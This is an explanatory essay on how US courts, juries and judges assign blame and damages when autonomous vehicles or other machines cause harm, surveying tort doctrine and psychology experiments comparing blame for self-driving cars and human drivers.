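# How juries and judges assess blame for harm caused by machines, and how this affects the AI systems firms build

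## What a court has to decide when a machine causes harm

When a machine injures someone, that person can sue for compensation, and a jury or judge decides who was at fault and what they owe. In the United States, such cases fall under tort law, the branch of civil law that deals with wrongful injury. Its rules first dealt with careless people and later with dangerous products as well. A self-driving car or a diagnostic program is a product that does a person's job, so both sets of rules can apply to it. Over roughly the last decade, psychologists and legal scholars have run experiments to test whether people judge such a system as they would judge a human who made the same error. If people judge the two differently for the same act and the same result, the difference is called a blame asymmetry. It matters to firms deciding whether to build a system that acts alone or one that keeps a human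 nominally in charge.

In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Rachlinski and Wistrich gave American trial judges an invented case that raises most of the legal questions. A driverless taxi owned by Yellow Cab is taking a passenger to the airport. A jaywalking woman glances at her phone to check that her daughter has got home from school. Light flashes off a mirrored-glass building, the taxi's sensors register a clear road, and the taxi hits her without braking. She has a badly sprained ankle, bruises and cuts, and sues for several thousand dollars in medical bills and lost wages, plus damages for pain and suffering.

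In 2022, Rachlinski and Wistrich could still call this science fiction. By August 2026, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had cars in 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

### Carelessness and defective products

The woman accuses Yellow Cab of negligence, which means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the circumstances. If a human had been driving, the court would face a familiar question, whether a careful driver who was briefly dazzled would have slowed down. Nobody was driving the taxi, so her lawyers have to look for someone who was careless earlier, perhaps the managers who sent the car out on that route or the engineers who tested its sensors against glare.

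People harmed by a machine may also sue its manufacturer. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, expect most suits over driverless cars to be defective-product claims against the manufacturer. That would be a large shift, since by their count American courts have resolved between 5,000 and 12,000 negligence claims over car accidents each year since 2000, but fewer than 200 product claims a year against vehicle makers.

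A product can be defective because one unit was made incorrectly, because the design was flawed, or because the maker gave too little warning. Marchant and Bazzi expect arguments over driverless cars to be mostly about design defects. Liability for defects is nominally "strict", meaning the injured person need not prove that anyone was careless. But states have gradually reintroduced reasonableness as a consideration, and a California court held in 1998 that in design cases "no practical difference exists between negligence and strict liability".

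American courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would have expected. According to the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), a model jury instruction, an injured pedestrian can rely on this test even if she bought nothing, because the product's "users" include anyone whose injury was reasonably foreseeable. Expert witnesses generally may not testify about what consumers expect, and the maker may not use expert evidence to argue that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors rely on their own sense of how safe the product should be, so this test probably leaves more room than any other rule in this area for their existing feelings about machines.

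Under the risk-utility test, the court decides whether the maker left out a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. Suppose an extra radar unit would have detected the pedestrian despite the glare. If, to use invented figures, fitting it to a fleet of 10,000 cars costs $500 a car, or $5 million, and would prevent injuries worth $8 million over the life of the fleet, then leaving it out was unreasonable. *Risk-Utility Balancing in Design Defect Cases*, a survey of appellate decisions, found that juries ordinarily weigh only the costs and benefits of the particular feature in dispute, although courts often describe the test as weighing the whole product's risks against its usefulness. If so, a manufacturer does not win simply by proving that its cars crash less often than human drivers do, because the pedestrian can reply that the radar would have prevented even more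 crashes.

The test depends on the state. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half the states have dropped or restricted the consumer-expectation test. Under New Jersey Courts' *5.40D-3 Design Defect* (1999), judges should use that test only in rare cases. When the Florida Supreme Court (2020) revised its jury instructions, it confirmed that a plaintiff may argue risk and benefit but does not have to. A jury later returned a verdict against Tesla over a crash in Florida. California allows both tests, as alternatives.

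Courts also disagree about whether the consumer-expectation test suits complicated machines. Marchant and Bazzi cite case law that treats it as unsuitable for technology that ordinary buyers do not understand. California's courts ask instead whether ordinary people can form a minimum expectation of safety about the particular accident, however complex the product. The test could plausibly apply to a car that drives straight into someone crossing the road. It seems less likely to apply to an argument about how a sensor should handle reflected light, and the taxi case could go either way.

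The remaining kind of defect is a failure to warn of dangers that the maker knew of, or could have known of from accepted scientific knowledge, when it sold the product. This rule does little to help a pedestrian, who never sees the manual. It matters more when a car drives itself part of the time and the maker has not made clear that the owner must keep paying attention.

### Cause, money and shares of fault

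The woman must also prove that the carelessness or defect caused her ankle injury. It must first be a cause in fact, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. If the taxi was so close when she stepped out that it could not have stopped even with perfect sensors, the glare made no difference and her claim against the maker fails. Many innocent things also pass this test, including the mirrored building that produced the flash and the daughter's walk home that led to the glance at the phone. Courts therefore also require a proximate cause, one close enough to the harm for the law to hold someone responsible for it. The daughter clearly would not be held responsible, but it is harder to say whether the building's owner would be. In California, jurors are instructed to decide whether the negligence or defect was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm.

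If the woman wins, she receives compensatory damages, money meant to make up for her loss. Her medical bills and lost wages can be documented, but pain and suffering has no market price, and juries and judges have wide latitude over it. She may also receive punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and deter others. These generally require conduct, such as hiding a known danger, that is much worse than an ordinary mistake. Marchant and Bazzi predict that juries will award punitive damages more often, and in larger amounts, against makers of driverless cars than they have against ordinary car makers.

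The woman was careless too. Under comparative fault, the court divides responsibility into percentages and reduces her compensation by her own share. If her losses are $10,000 and she bears 40 percent of the fault, she collects $6,000. At 50 percent she collects $5,000, but at 51 percent she collects nothing in Minnesota, Ohio, Texas and many other states, which bar recovery by a plaintiff who is more at fault than the defendant. California has no such cut-off. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability* (2024), her negligence reduces the award by a percentage, so at 51 percent she would still receive $4,900.

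The cut-off can turn a modest difference in blame into a large difference in money. A court might put 55 percent of the fault on the pedestrian if a human driver hit her, but only 45 percent if a machine did. In Ohio, she would then get nothing from the driver's employer but $5,500 from the company using the machine.

### Judge, jury and expert

In an American jury trial, the jurors decide what happened, whether the defendant was at fault, what percentage of the fault each party bears and how much to award. The judge tells them the law. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 5000. Duties of the Judge and Jury* (2026) instructs jurors to follow it exactly as the judge gives it, "even if you disagree with it". The judge also decides which evidence and expert witnesses the jurors hear and which questions go to them. In California, for instance, the judge first rules on whether the consumer-expectation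 test could apply to the product. After the verdict, the losing side can ask the judge to reduce the award, order a new trial, or set the verdict aside because no reasonable jury could have reached it on the evidence.

Some cases have no jury. The taxi case is a bench trial, in which a single judge finds the facts, applies the law and sets the damages. Judges' own reactions to machines therefore affect both the cases they decide alone and the rulings that shape later cases.

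Courts in some other countries rely more on experts. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) compare how the United States and Germany handle medical negligence. In both countries the patient must show that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. In American courts, each side hires its own medical experts, and lay jurors choose between them. German courts routinely appoint an independent expert, whose opinion on whether the doctor met the standard of care is often decisive. Research on how German courts judge the use of medical AI would therefore need to study the doctors who write these expert reports rather than jurors.

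Judges and juries decide few of these disputes. Insurers pay most road-accident claims without a lawsuit, and most lawsuits settle. The settlement amount depends on what the parties think a court would do. If both sides put the chance of a $100,000 verdict at 60 percent, the claim is worth about $60,000 before legal costs. If they come to believe, before any trial, that jurors dislike driverless cars, and raise the chance to 80 percent, the claim is worth about $80,000.

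In December 2017 a motorcyclist in San Francisco collided with a General Motors test car in self-driving mode. The police report blamed only the motorcyclist, but General Motors settled anyway, on undisclosed terms that the motorcyclist's lawyer called satisfactory. Marchant and Bazzi wonder whether the company feared bad publicity or a jury's reaction to an exotic technology; outsiders cannot tell. A firm deciding what to build has to predict jury reactions years earlier, so the verdicts it expects can shape a design even if actual verdicts differ.

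### Who must watch the road

Yellow Cab's taxi had nobody in the driver's seat, but most cars with automated features have someone there, and the central issue after a crash is often what that person was supposed to be doing. The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, whose *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of automation. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes what the human does at each level.

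| Level | SAE's name | What the system does when engaged | Who must watch the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | The driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers, or controls speed | The driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | The driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives, under limited conditions | The system, but a human must take over on request |
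| 4 | High driving automation | Drives, within limited areas or conditions | The system |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives on all roads, in all conditions | The system |

An SAE level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at Level 2 on the highway and Level 0 in a car park. It also describes the role the designers gave the human, even if the human doesn't perform it. In SAE's example, a driver who stops monitoring the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. After a crash, the manufacturer can argue that the driver was supposed to be watching the road, and the injured person's lawyers can answer that the manufacturer should have foreseen the inattention.

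At Levels 1 to 3, a human and a machine share control, meaning that one does the task and the other can step in. Level 3 depends on the handoff, when control passes from one to the other. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite a finding that a human may need up to 40 seconds to take over after a warning, which is far too long if there is a pedestrian ahead. A crash at this level can lead to a dispute over whether the car or the person was in charge. At Levels 4 and 5, the occupants are only passengers, and "autonomous vehicle" here means a vehicle operating at either of those levels. The imaginary taxi is a Level 5 vehicle. Waymo describes its vehicles as Level 4 in a crash report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

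### How researchers measure blame

Trials over autonomous vehicles are still too rare, and too different from one another, to show whether courts treat machines more harshly than people. Most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which people read randomly assigned versions of a short story and judge those involved. In the taxi study, some judges read that glare had fooled the self-driving car's sensors, and others read that it had fooled a human driver's eyes. The other details, including the street, the phone and the ankle, were the same in both versions.

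Tacconelli and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to read one of four versions of a story about a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed after chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. The researchers told all participants that the doctor's decision had caused the harm. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

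Random assignment matters because people differ in how they feel about technology, doctors and lawsuits. If readers chose which version to read, those who distrust computers might end up in the same group. Random assignment spreads them about evenly, so if the groups' average answers differ by more than chance would produce, the changed wording caused the difference.

The reason for this effect is harder to establish. The phrase "self-driving car" may bring to mind ideas that the researchers never mentioned. Rachlinski and Wistrich told all their judges that self-driving and human-driven cars had similar accident rates, which should have discouraged them from assuming that the self-driving car was safer. But they concede that some judges may still have imagined the driverless taxi hitting harder, since human drivers often brake at the last instant. Reading a page of text, with no witnesses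 or deliberation, is also very different from a trial.

Studies also differ in the comparison they make. The taxi experiment compares a machine in one version of the scenario with a human in another, while experiments on shared control often ask people to divide blame between a human and a machine in the same car. Their findings could differ without conflicting, because a machine might well receive more blame than a lone human driver would for the same crash, but less than a human who was supposed to be supervising it.

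Studies also differ in what they ask participants to judge, and the different judgments are easy to confuse. Blame is a moral judgment, usually a rating on a scale. Causal responsibility is how far someone or something brought the harm about. A driver who has an unforeseeable heart attack, for example, causes a crash without deserving blame for it. Legal liability is whether the defendant must answer for the harm under a rule, and under strict liability a defendant can be liable without being to blame. Percentages of fault also measure liability, but every point added to the taxi company's share is taken from the pedestrian's.

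The size of the award is the measure closest to what firms care about, but it is also the noisiest. Most awards are moderate and a few are enormous, so the average and the median can give different impressions of the same data. Rachlinski and Wistrich isolated the award decision in a second version of their case, in which the pedestrian was using a crosswalk, the company had accepted full liability, and the parties had already settled the medical bills and lost wages. The judges only had to decide how much to award for pain and suffering. Fault was no longer supposed to affect the amount, but it might have, because in some earlier studies mock jurors (participants asked to decide a case as a real juror would) awarded more compensation when they thought the defendant was more culpable.

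## Psychological theories of why machines might be blamed more, or less

Most psychological explanations for why people might blame machines and humans differently predate the first experiments on driverless cars. The evidence for them comes from stories about cancer doctors, stockbrokers, burglars and fire alarms. Several of the explanations predict that people will blame a machine more than a human who makes the same error, and others predict that they will blame it less. The explanations also differ on what should make the gap grow or shrink, so experiments can distinguish between them.

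### Unusual conduct

People tend to react more harshly to a bad outcome when something unusual led to it. In *A Normality Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Prentice and Koehler (2003) gave 211 students a malpractice case about a woman who died of colon cancer. Some read that her doctor had used a conventional treatment, others an unconventional one. In every version, three credible experts testified that the other treatment would have given her a normal, cancer-free life. The researchers also varied whether the doctor had switched her treatment or left it unchanged, because earlier work suggested that people blame harmful actions more than harmful omissions.

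Among students who read that the doctor had switched treatments, 68 percent found negligence if the new treatment was unconventional and 48 percent if it was conventional. When the doctor had not switched, the figures were 62 and 50 percent. Whether the doctor switched made almost no difference. The students then deliberated in small juries for up to 20 minutes, and the gap remained, with 76 percent of juries finding for the family in the unconventional version and 50 percent in the conventional one. A second experiment, about a financial adviser who lost most of a client's $1 million, produced the same pattern in verdicts.

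Prentice and Koehler's main explanation is that people more easily think "if only" when harm follows an unusual choice. After a driverless taxi hits someone, people can easily imagine a human at the wheel instead, but few yet look at an ordinary crash and wish a computer had been driving. On this theory, the difference in blame should fade as driverless cars become common, so jurors in a city full of them should already be more lenient than jurors elsewhere. The difference could even reverse if driving a car yourself comes to seem odd.

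The doctor's case may exaggerate the effect, though. Malpractice law compares a doctor's conduct with what other careful practitioners do, so a juror who held an unconventional treatment against the doctor was not obviously being irrational.

### Betrayal and artificial hazards

In the same year, Koehler and Andrew Gershoff published experiments on a different reaction, people's response to harm from someone or something that ought to protect them. People responded more negatively to a burglary by a security guard than to the same burglary by an ordinary thief. Rachlinski and Wistrich report that undergraduates also awarded punitive damages more often, and in larger amounts, when a defective fire alarm had caused a fire than when a defective refrigerator had. Companies promote driverless cars as safer than human drivers, so a crash could look more like the fire alarm's failure than the refrigerator's.

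*Moral heuristics* (Sunstein, 2005) describes another experiment by Koehler and Gershoff, who asked people to choose between two equally priced cars. Out of 10,000 drivers in serious accidents, 200 would die in the first car. In the second, the impact would kill 100 and the airbag would kill one more. Over two-thirds of participants chose the first car. When the researchers offered the same odds without mentioning a deadly airbag, people picked the lower risk, so they had understood the numbers.

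Researchers disagree about whether a machine can betray anyone. Aimone, Ball and King-Casas (2015), in *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, note that some define betrayal as a person deliberately breaking trust for gain, while others, including Koehler and Gershoff, apply the term to objects too. In a six-country study, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal Aversion*, found that people were less willing to take a risk when another person would decide the outcome than when chance would. Under the narrower definition, then, a self-driving car's failures should provoke less anger than a human driver's if the car seems more like chance than like a person.

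People also vary a good deal. Aimone and colleagues had 56 students play two kinds of game for money, one in which they relied on another person and one in which they relied on chance. About 45 percent wanted better odds before relying on a person, but 32 percent wanted better odds before relying on chance, so a jury might well contain both types.

Betrayal and unusualness appear to affect people's judgments through different psychological processes. Koehler and Gershoff (2011), in *Safety First?*, found that people were more willing to choose the safer product, despite its small betrayal risk, when something dampened their emotional response, such as seeing a picture of the risks or choosing for someone else. By contrast, when Prentice and Koehler asked their jurors whether they felt betrayed, angry or disgusted, the answers were much the same for both kinds of treatment.

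The two theories also differ on whether it matters who is hurt. A passenger has relied on the taxi to get to the airport safely, while the woman crossing the road has not. If betrayal drives the extra blame, it should be larger when the passenger is hurt, and larger still if the company advertised the car as a safety device. If unusualness drives it, neither the victim nor the advertising should matter much.

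Rachlinski and Wistrich also suggest that people may dislike anything artificial. In one experiment they cite, people judged the deaths of fifteen people from sulfur dioxide to be more severe when the gas came from a factory than when it came from a volcano. In another, people were ten times more likely to choose a sunburn from the sun than an equally bad one from a tanning bed. Sunstein suspects that many such reactions follow a rule of thumb against tampering with nature. Because people rated the harm itself as worse, they might award more damages for a sprained ankle if a computer had been driving, even after the company had accepted fault.

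The comparison with driving is strained, however. Cars are artificial whoever drives them, as Rachlinski and Wistrich acknowledge. Unlike a volcano, a factory also has owners and managers to blame. Perhaps people simply find harm worse when somebody is answerable for it. In that case, an injury from a human driver should seem at least as bad as one from a machine.

### Mistakes by algorithms

The best-known evidence that people forgive machines less readily than humans comes from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. Participants could bet on forecasts from a statistical model or from a human. Those who had watched the model perform, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to bet on it, even though it was more accurate than the human. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who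 makes similar errors.

Nobody was hurt in those experiments, and a person can stop using a forecasting model without thinking that anyone did wrong. To blame a machine, rather than just lose confidence in it, a person must also believe that it should not make mistakes, or at least should not have made that one. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that people expect humans to fail but expect machines to do better. They also cite a study in which people rejected automated advice when it fell short of high expectations.

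If blame depends on expectations, a company could reduce it by warning the public that its machine is imperfect. Blame should also depend on the kind of error. Glare dazzles people as well as sensors, so the taxi case may be a mild test of this theory. A car that stopped dead for a plastic bag might look much more foolish.

This theory and the normality bias make opposite predictions about the long run. Under the normality bias, driverless cars should attract less blame as they become familiar. But if they also become very reliable, people will expect more of them, and each crash could attract more blame than before.

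Expectations and aversion both vary by task. One review that Rachlinski and Wistrich cite found that people were averse to algorithms in medical and economic decisions and in moral decisions about driving, but preferred them for visual estimation and for forecasting which songs would succeed, a pattern that a general dislike of computers would not explain.

### The company behind the machine

The defendant in a case about a human driver is usually an individual, but in a driverless-car case it will usually be a company. Hans and Ermann (1989), in *Responses to Corporate Versus Individual Wrongdoing*, tested the effect of this difference alone. They gave 201 students a story about five workers who fell ill while clearing debris from a vacant lot. The workers had complained of dizziness and been told to carry on, and inspectors later found a toxic substance in the debris. Half the students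 read that "Mr. Jones" had hired the workers, and the other half read that the "Jones Corporation" had.

The students judged the corporation more reckless and more morally wrong than Mr. Jones for the same conduct. In both versions they awarded the workers almost the full amount of their hospital bills, an average of $38,069 from Mr. Jones and $40,000 from the corporation. For pain and suffering, where they had the most freedom, their average award against the corporation was more than twice their average award against Mr. Jones.

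Students also thought that Mr. Jones was more likely to go bankrupt, so they might have awarded more against the corporation only because it could afford to pay. MacCoun (1996), in *Differential Treatment of Corporate Defendants by Juries*, tested this by including a wealthy individual. According to The Jury Expert's *Putting a Face on the Corporate Defendant* (2011), MacCoun's participants found the corporation liable more often than either a rich or a poor individual, and awarded more against it, so wealth alone does not explain the difference. Hans and Ermann's explanation is that people expect an organization full of specialists to foresee more than one person can.

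However, Hans (1996), in *Contested Role of the Civil Jury in Business Litigation*, drew on interviews with jurors, a mock-jury study and an opinion survey, and found that jurors were suspicious of plaintiffs who sued businesses. Jurors may hold a company to a higher standard of care and still decide in its favor because they distrust the person suing it.

When Rachlinski and Wistrich asked judges to set damages, they held this factor steady by making the same company, Yellow Cab, the defendant whether a human or a computer was driving. Judges may still see a human driver's error as one employee's lapse and a computer's error as the company's own decision. The theory about corporations could therefore explain part of any difference in how they treat the two cases.

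### Why a machine might escape blame

Other theories start from the idea that blame requires a mind. In 2007 the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published a survey in which more than 2,000 people compared the mental abilities of thirteen characters, including a baby, a dog, a robot and God. The answers fell along two main dimensions. Experience was the capacity to feel things like pain and fear, and agency was the capacity to plan, exercise self-control and tell right from wrong. The more agency people saw in a character, the more they thought it deserved punishment if it caused a death. People rated the robot well below an adult human on agency, so they should be less inclined to blame it.

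In 2014, Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe published a model that breaks blame into steps. Someone who learns of a harmful event asks who or what caused it, and then whether the agent acted intentionally. If so, blame depends on the agent's reasons. If not, it depends on whether the agent was obliged to prevent the harm and could have done so.

The model applies easily to a human taxi driver. The driver did not mean to hit the pedestrian but had a duty to watch for her, and perhaps could have slowed down when the glare came. When a computer is driving, people may accept that it caused the injury and could have braked, but be unsure whether software can have a duty to anyone. They might then stop blaming and call the crash bad luck. Or they might repeat the same steps for the engineers, who certainly had duties and made their decisions months earlier.

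Software doesn't pay damages, and a juror who thinks it absurd to blame a computer can still find its maker negligent. An experiment that measures only how much people blame "the car" could therefore understate the company's risk of being held liable.

Judgments about responsibility also affect judgments about cause. In a story by the psychologist Mark Alicke, a young man speeds home and has a collision. People were more likely to name him as the main cause when he was hurrying to hide cocaine from his parents than when he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for them, although his motive made no difference to how the cars collided. Similarly, Prentice and Koehler found that jurors were more likely to agree that a doctor had caused a death when the treatment was unconventional, even though the expert evidence was the same. If people see a machine as less responsible than a human, they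 may also see it as less of a cause. That could help a defendant who disputes proximate cause, and count against any human who was in the car.

### Comparisons that would separate the theories

Putting a human supervisor in a self-driving car is a useful test because the theories predict different results. If people assign blame according to who has a mind, blame should shift to the supervisor, the only one in the car who could clearly understand a duty and neglect it. If people blame the machine because it is unusual or because it made a mistake that machines should not make, they should still blame it a good deal, since the supervisor's presence changes neither fact.

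But any second party gives people someone else to blame. A fair test would therefore include a learner driver with an instructor beside them. Suppose that adding a supervisor lowers blame for the machine from 8 to 5 on a ten-point scale, and adding an instructor also lowers blame for the learner from 8 to 5. The machine's lack of a mind would then have made no visible difference. If blame for the learner fell only to 7, the theories about minds would look much stronger.

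Supervisors also usually fail by not intervening, so they should be blamed less if people excuse omissions. Prentice and Koehler's results give little reason to expect this, since doctors who left a bad treatment in place were judged no more leniently than those who switched to one. However, those doctors had deliberately considered the alternative, so the results may not apply to a supervisor who was daydreaming and never considered intervening.

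The theories also differ in whether they apply to compensation as well as fault. Those about foresight, duty and reckless companies concern what the defendant did, so they don't directly explain a higher award for the same ankle injury once the company has accepted liability. A dislike of artificial hazards does, because it makes the injury itself seem worse, and a sense of betrayal may have the same effect.

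Jurors may use compensation to punish, so a higher award would not by itself show that they thought the injury was worse. *The Outrage Heuristic* (Sunstein, 2025) reports that people's outrage at a defendant's conduct closely predicts how severely they want to punish it. That outrage could also raise an award for pain and suffering. Researchers could check by asking participants how badly the woman was hurt as well as how much money she should get. If the machine version produced higher awards but the same injury ratings, punishment would be the likelier explanation.

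### Bias or reasonable expectation

Blaming a machine more than a human is a bias only if the two deserve the same treatment, and there are decent reasons to think they sometimes do not. A dazzled driver has perhaps a second to react, while the taxi's engineers could have spent months testing its sensors against mirrored glass. The philosopher Patrick Lin, whom Rachlinski and Wistrich quote, argues that programmers "do have the time to get it right" and therefore bear more responsibility for bad outcomes. Unlike drivers, computers can also watch every direction at once and never get tired.

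It can also be sensible to lose confidence in a machine after a single error. Thousands of cars may run the same software, so if one misses a pedestrian in glare, the others probably would too. A human driver's lapse is much weaker evidence about other drivers. This reasoning is a weaker defence of the people in the Dietvorst experiments, who lost confidence in the model even when they had seen it outperform the human.

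Engineers have time to plan, but they cannot foresee everything. They write software for millions of journeys, and a car that braked hard at every flash of light would be hit from behind. They could choose carefully how the car handles glare, and it could still injure someone. Lin's argument justifies more blame for a poor design decision, but a crash does not prove that anyone made one. Under the consumer-expectation test, though, a juror who expects a driverless car to avoid pedestrians is following the law, even if engineers think that expectation is unrealistic.

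The argument over betrayal is similar. Sunstein accepts that a theft by a babysitter can be worse than a theft by a stranger, because the family loses its trust in babysitters as well as its money. But an airbag is only a product, and he thinks people should choose the one that leaves them safest overall. Koehler and Gershoff (2005), in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, reply that it may be reasonable to avoid a safety product that might betray you. However, they are defending a choice about one's own risks, whereas a juror's verdict can affect other people's risks.

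Rachlinski and Wistrich worry most about those effects. They cite the legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods, who argues that an algorithm should be judged by whether it does better than current methods, and a survey in which people wanted driverless cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Waiting for cars that safe could lead to many avoidable deaths if slightly safer ones were available sooner. Even deserved blame can have bad consequences, and people seem to give them little weight. Sunstein describes a study in which participants set penalties for companies whose vaccines or birth-control pills had harmed someone. In one case a higher penalty would make the company try harder to make its products safer, while in the other it would probably make the company withdraw the product, leaving less safe ones on the market. Most participants, including a group of judges, chose the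 same penalty in both cases.

Experiments can narrow the dispute by telling participants that the machine has the same accident rate as human drivers, that it had no more warning of the pedestrian than a person would have had, and that its engineers had tested it properly for glare. If the extra blame disappears, participants had probably been making a guess about the design, and perhaps a fair one. If they still blame the machine more than they would a human driver, "bias" is a better word for the difference.

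Extra compensation is harder to defend, because the months the engineers had to think did not make the woman's ankle more painful. Someone could argue that betrayal is itself an injury, but that argument applies better to the passenger than to the pedestrian, who trusted the taxi no more than any other car on the road.

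## Experiments that compare a self-driving car with a human driver in the same crash

Several teams of researchers have tested whether people blame AI and human drivers differently, using crash stories that differ only in who was driving. In 2020, Hong, Wang and Lanz tested 284 people with a story in which a car hit a jaywalking pedestrian. The driver was either an AI or a human, and the victim either survived or died. Participants blamed the AI more than the human, and blamed both more when the victim died. Most later experiments also found more blame for the AI, but the size of the gap varies, and in some stories it disappears or reverses.

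### Stories that change only the driver

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, gave 259 people in China a story in which a supermarket chain's vehicle swerves to avoid another vehicle that suddenly changes lanes, loses control and kills a pedestrian on the sidewalk. The crash was the same whether the vehicle was fully automated or driven by a person. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average blame rating was 6.7 for the automated version and 5.2 for the human one. Participants also thought the machine had done more to cause the death than the human driver had, with average ratings of 6.8 and 6.1.

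The blame gap was 0.59 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. In a randomly chosen pair of readers, one for each version, the one who had read about the machine would give the higher rating about 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference.

However, the two groups answered slightly different questions. One rated "the driver", while the other rated "the automated driving system and its manufacturer" together, and neither rated the supermarket. People tend to judge a corporation more harshly than an individual for the same conduct, so mentioning the manufacturer may explain some of the gap. The combined question may still be a better guide to a lawsuit, since the manufacturer is likely to be a defendant.

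The wording came from earlier experiments by Peng Liu and Yong Du, who coined "blame attribution asymmetry". Chu and colleagues reanalyzed one of these experiments, in which 325 Chinese participants read a news report about a partly automated car that had killed a pedestrian. Either the human driver or the automated system had caused the crash. Blame averaged 7.9 for the system and its manufacturer and 7.4 for the human, a gap of 0.27 standard deviations. Only one of the two was at fault in each version, so the comparison resembles the one between a lone machine and a lone human. When the human and the system both make mistakes in the same car, people blame the human more, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*.

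Liu and Du's stories also gave the two drivers different reasons for crashing. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues point out in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (2023) that the system had suffered a "malfunction" while the human had been inattentive. A malfunction suggests a defect that someone at the factory should have caught, whereas inattention is a familiar human failing, though hardly an excuse. Participants may have been comparing these reasons as much as the drivers themselves.

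People may also see the harm differently. In 2019, Liu, Du and Zhigang Xu reported that people judged the same crash to be more severe when it involved a self-driving car, regardless of who caused it or whether the victim was injured or killed. Rachlinski and Wistrich found something similar among judges. Liu and his colleagues attributed this to emotion, and in the reanalyzed experiment the self-driving car's crash provoked stronger negative feelings, 7.8 against 7.0 out of 10. But emotion cannot be the whole explanation, because in the supermarket story both versions scored about 7.4 for negative feelings and the blame gap was larger.

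### Difficult and foreseeable dangers

If people blame machines more than humans because they expect more of them, the difference in blame should depend on the kind of danger. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) expected, in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, that people would blame a machine more in situations that demand fast calculation and less in unfamiliar ones that call for improvisation, such as when a driver can pass a stationary vehicle only by illegally crossing the center line.

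The researchers randomly assigned 198 people to read six crash stories, all simple or all complex, with either a human or a machine driving. Participants then scored how much the driver was to blame for the crash and how much the driver had caused it. They blamed machines more than humans, and blamed both more for failing in simple situations. A second experiment, with 317 people and five stories each, added unfamiliar situations. On a 100-point scale, average blame was about 73 in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones, so people evidently made allowances for difficulty. They still blamed the machine more than the human in complex and unfamiliar situations, contrary to the researchers' expectations. In simple situations the comparison was inconclusive.

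After reading the stories, participants in the second experiment also said they had been more inclined to expect a mistake from the machine than from the human. This fits poorly with the theory that people blame machines because they think machines drive better. Franklin and colleagues consider it possible that people's views of how well a machine ought to drive are separate from their predictions of how well it will, but they had no data to test this. They also warn that the stories may have influenced the predictions.

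Zhang and colleagues found a clearer exception. They asked 206 UK residents to imagine being a passenger in "Vehicle X". Half were told that an advanced autonomous system was driving, and half that an experienced person was. Both drivers had an "impeccable safety record". Each participant read about six dangers, with three outcomes for each: a near miss, damage without injury, and an injury. They rated on an 11-point scale how much the driver or the system was to blame. The question did not mention a manufacturer.

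Participants blamed the autonomous system more in five of the six scenarios: a child running out between parked cars, a pedestrian crossing, a deer, a falling tree and a car pulling out of an intersection. They blamed the human driver more in the sixth, in which passengers who had just got off a bus crossed the road in front of it. This exception was large enough that the difference across all six scenarios together was not statistically significant when *The Blame Game* (2021) first reported the experiment.

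Zhang and colleagues suspected that the bus scenario was different because an alert person would have anticipated the danger. People who get off a bus often cross the road, and a human driver would be expected to know that. A deer appears without such warning, so avoiding it depends mainly on fast reactions, where people expect machines to excel.

They tested this idea on another 200 people, using pairs of stories with stronger or weaker clues. In one pair, a pedestrian about to step out was facing the road or facing away from it. In another, two people at the roadside were quarreling or chatting pleasantly. In a third, pedestrians emerged from in front of a bus or a parked truck. Participants blamed the machine more when the clues were weak and the human more when the clues were strong. The result supports the explanation only modestly, because the combination of clue and driver accounted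 for about 2 percent of the variation in blame.

This finding suggests that a jury could excuse a robotaxi that failed to guess what a person was about to do. But people may stop believing that machines are bad at guessing, especially if robotaxi companies advertise that their cars can predict what pedestrians will do.

### Breaking the rules and following them

A driver or self-driving system that meets an obstacle sometimes has to decide whether to cross the center line. Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues studied this choice in three UK experiments, reported in *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (2026). The drivers and systems again had impeccable records. Each participant read nine stories, some about emergencies, such as a trailer coming loose ahead, and others about unhurried situations, such as meeting a slow cyclist.

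In the first experiment, with 129 people, the vehicle crossed a broken white line, which British law allows when it is safe. Participants blamed the machine more than the human driver in the emergencies, but found no significant difference in the unhurried situations. In the second, with 152 people, the vehicle crossed a double solid line, which was illegal. Participants blamed the machine more in both kinds of situation, rating its blame at 4.5 out of 10 on average, against 3.9 for the human.

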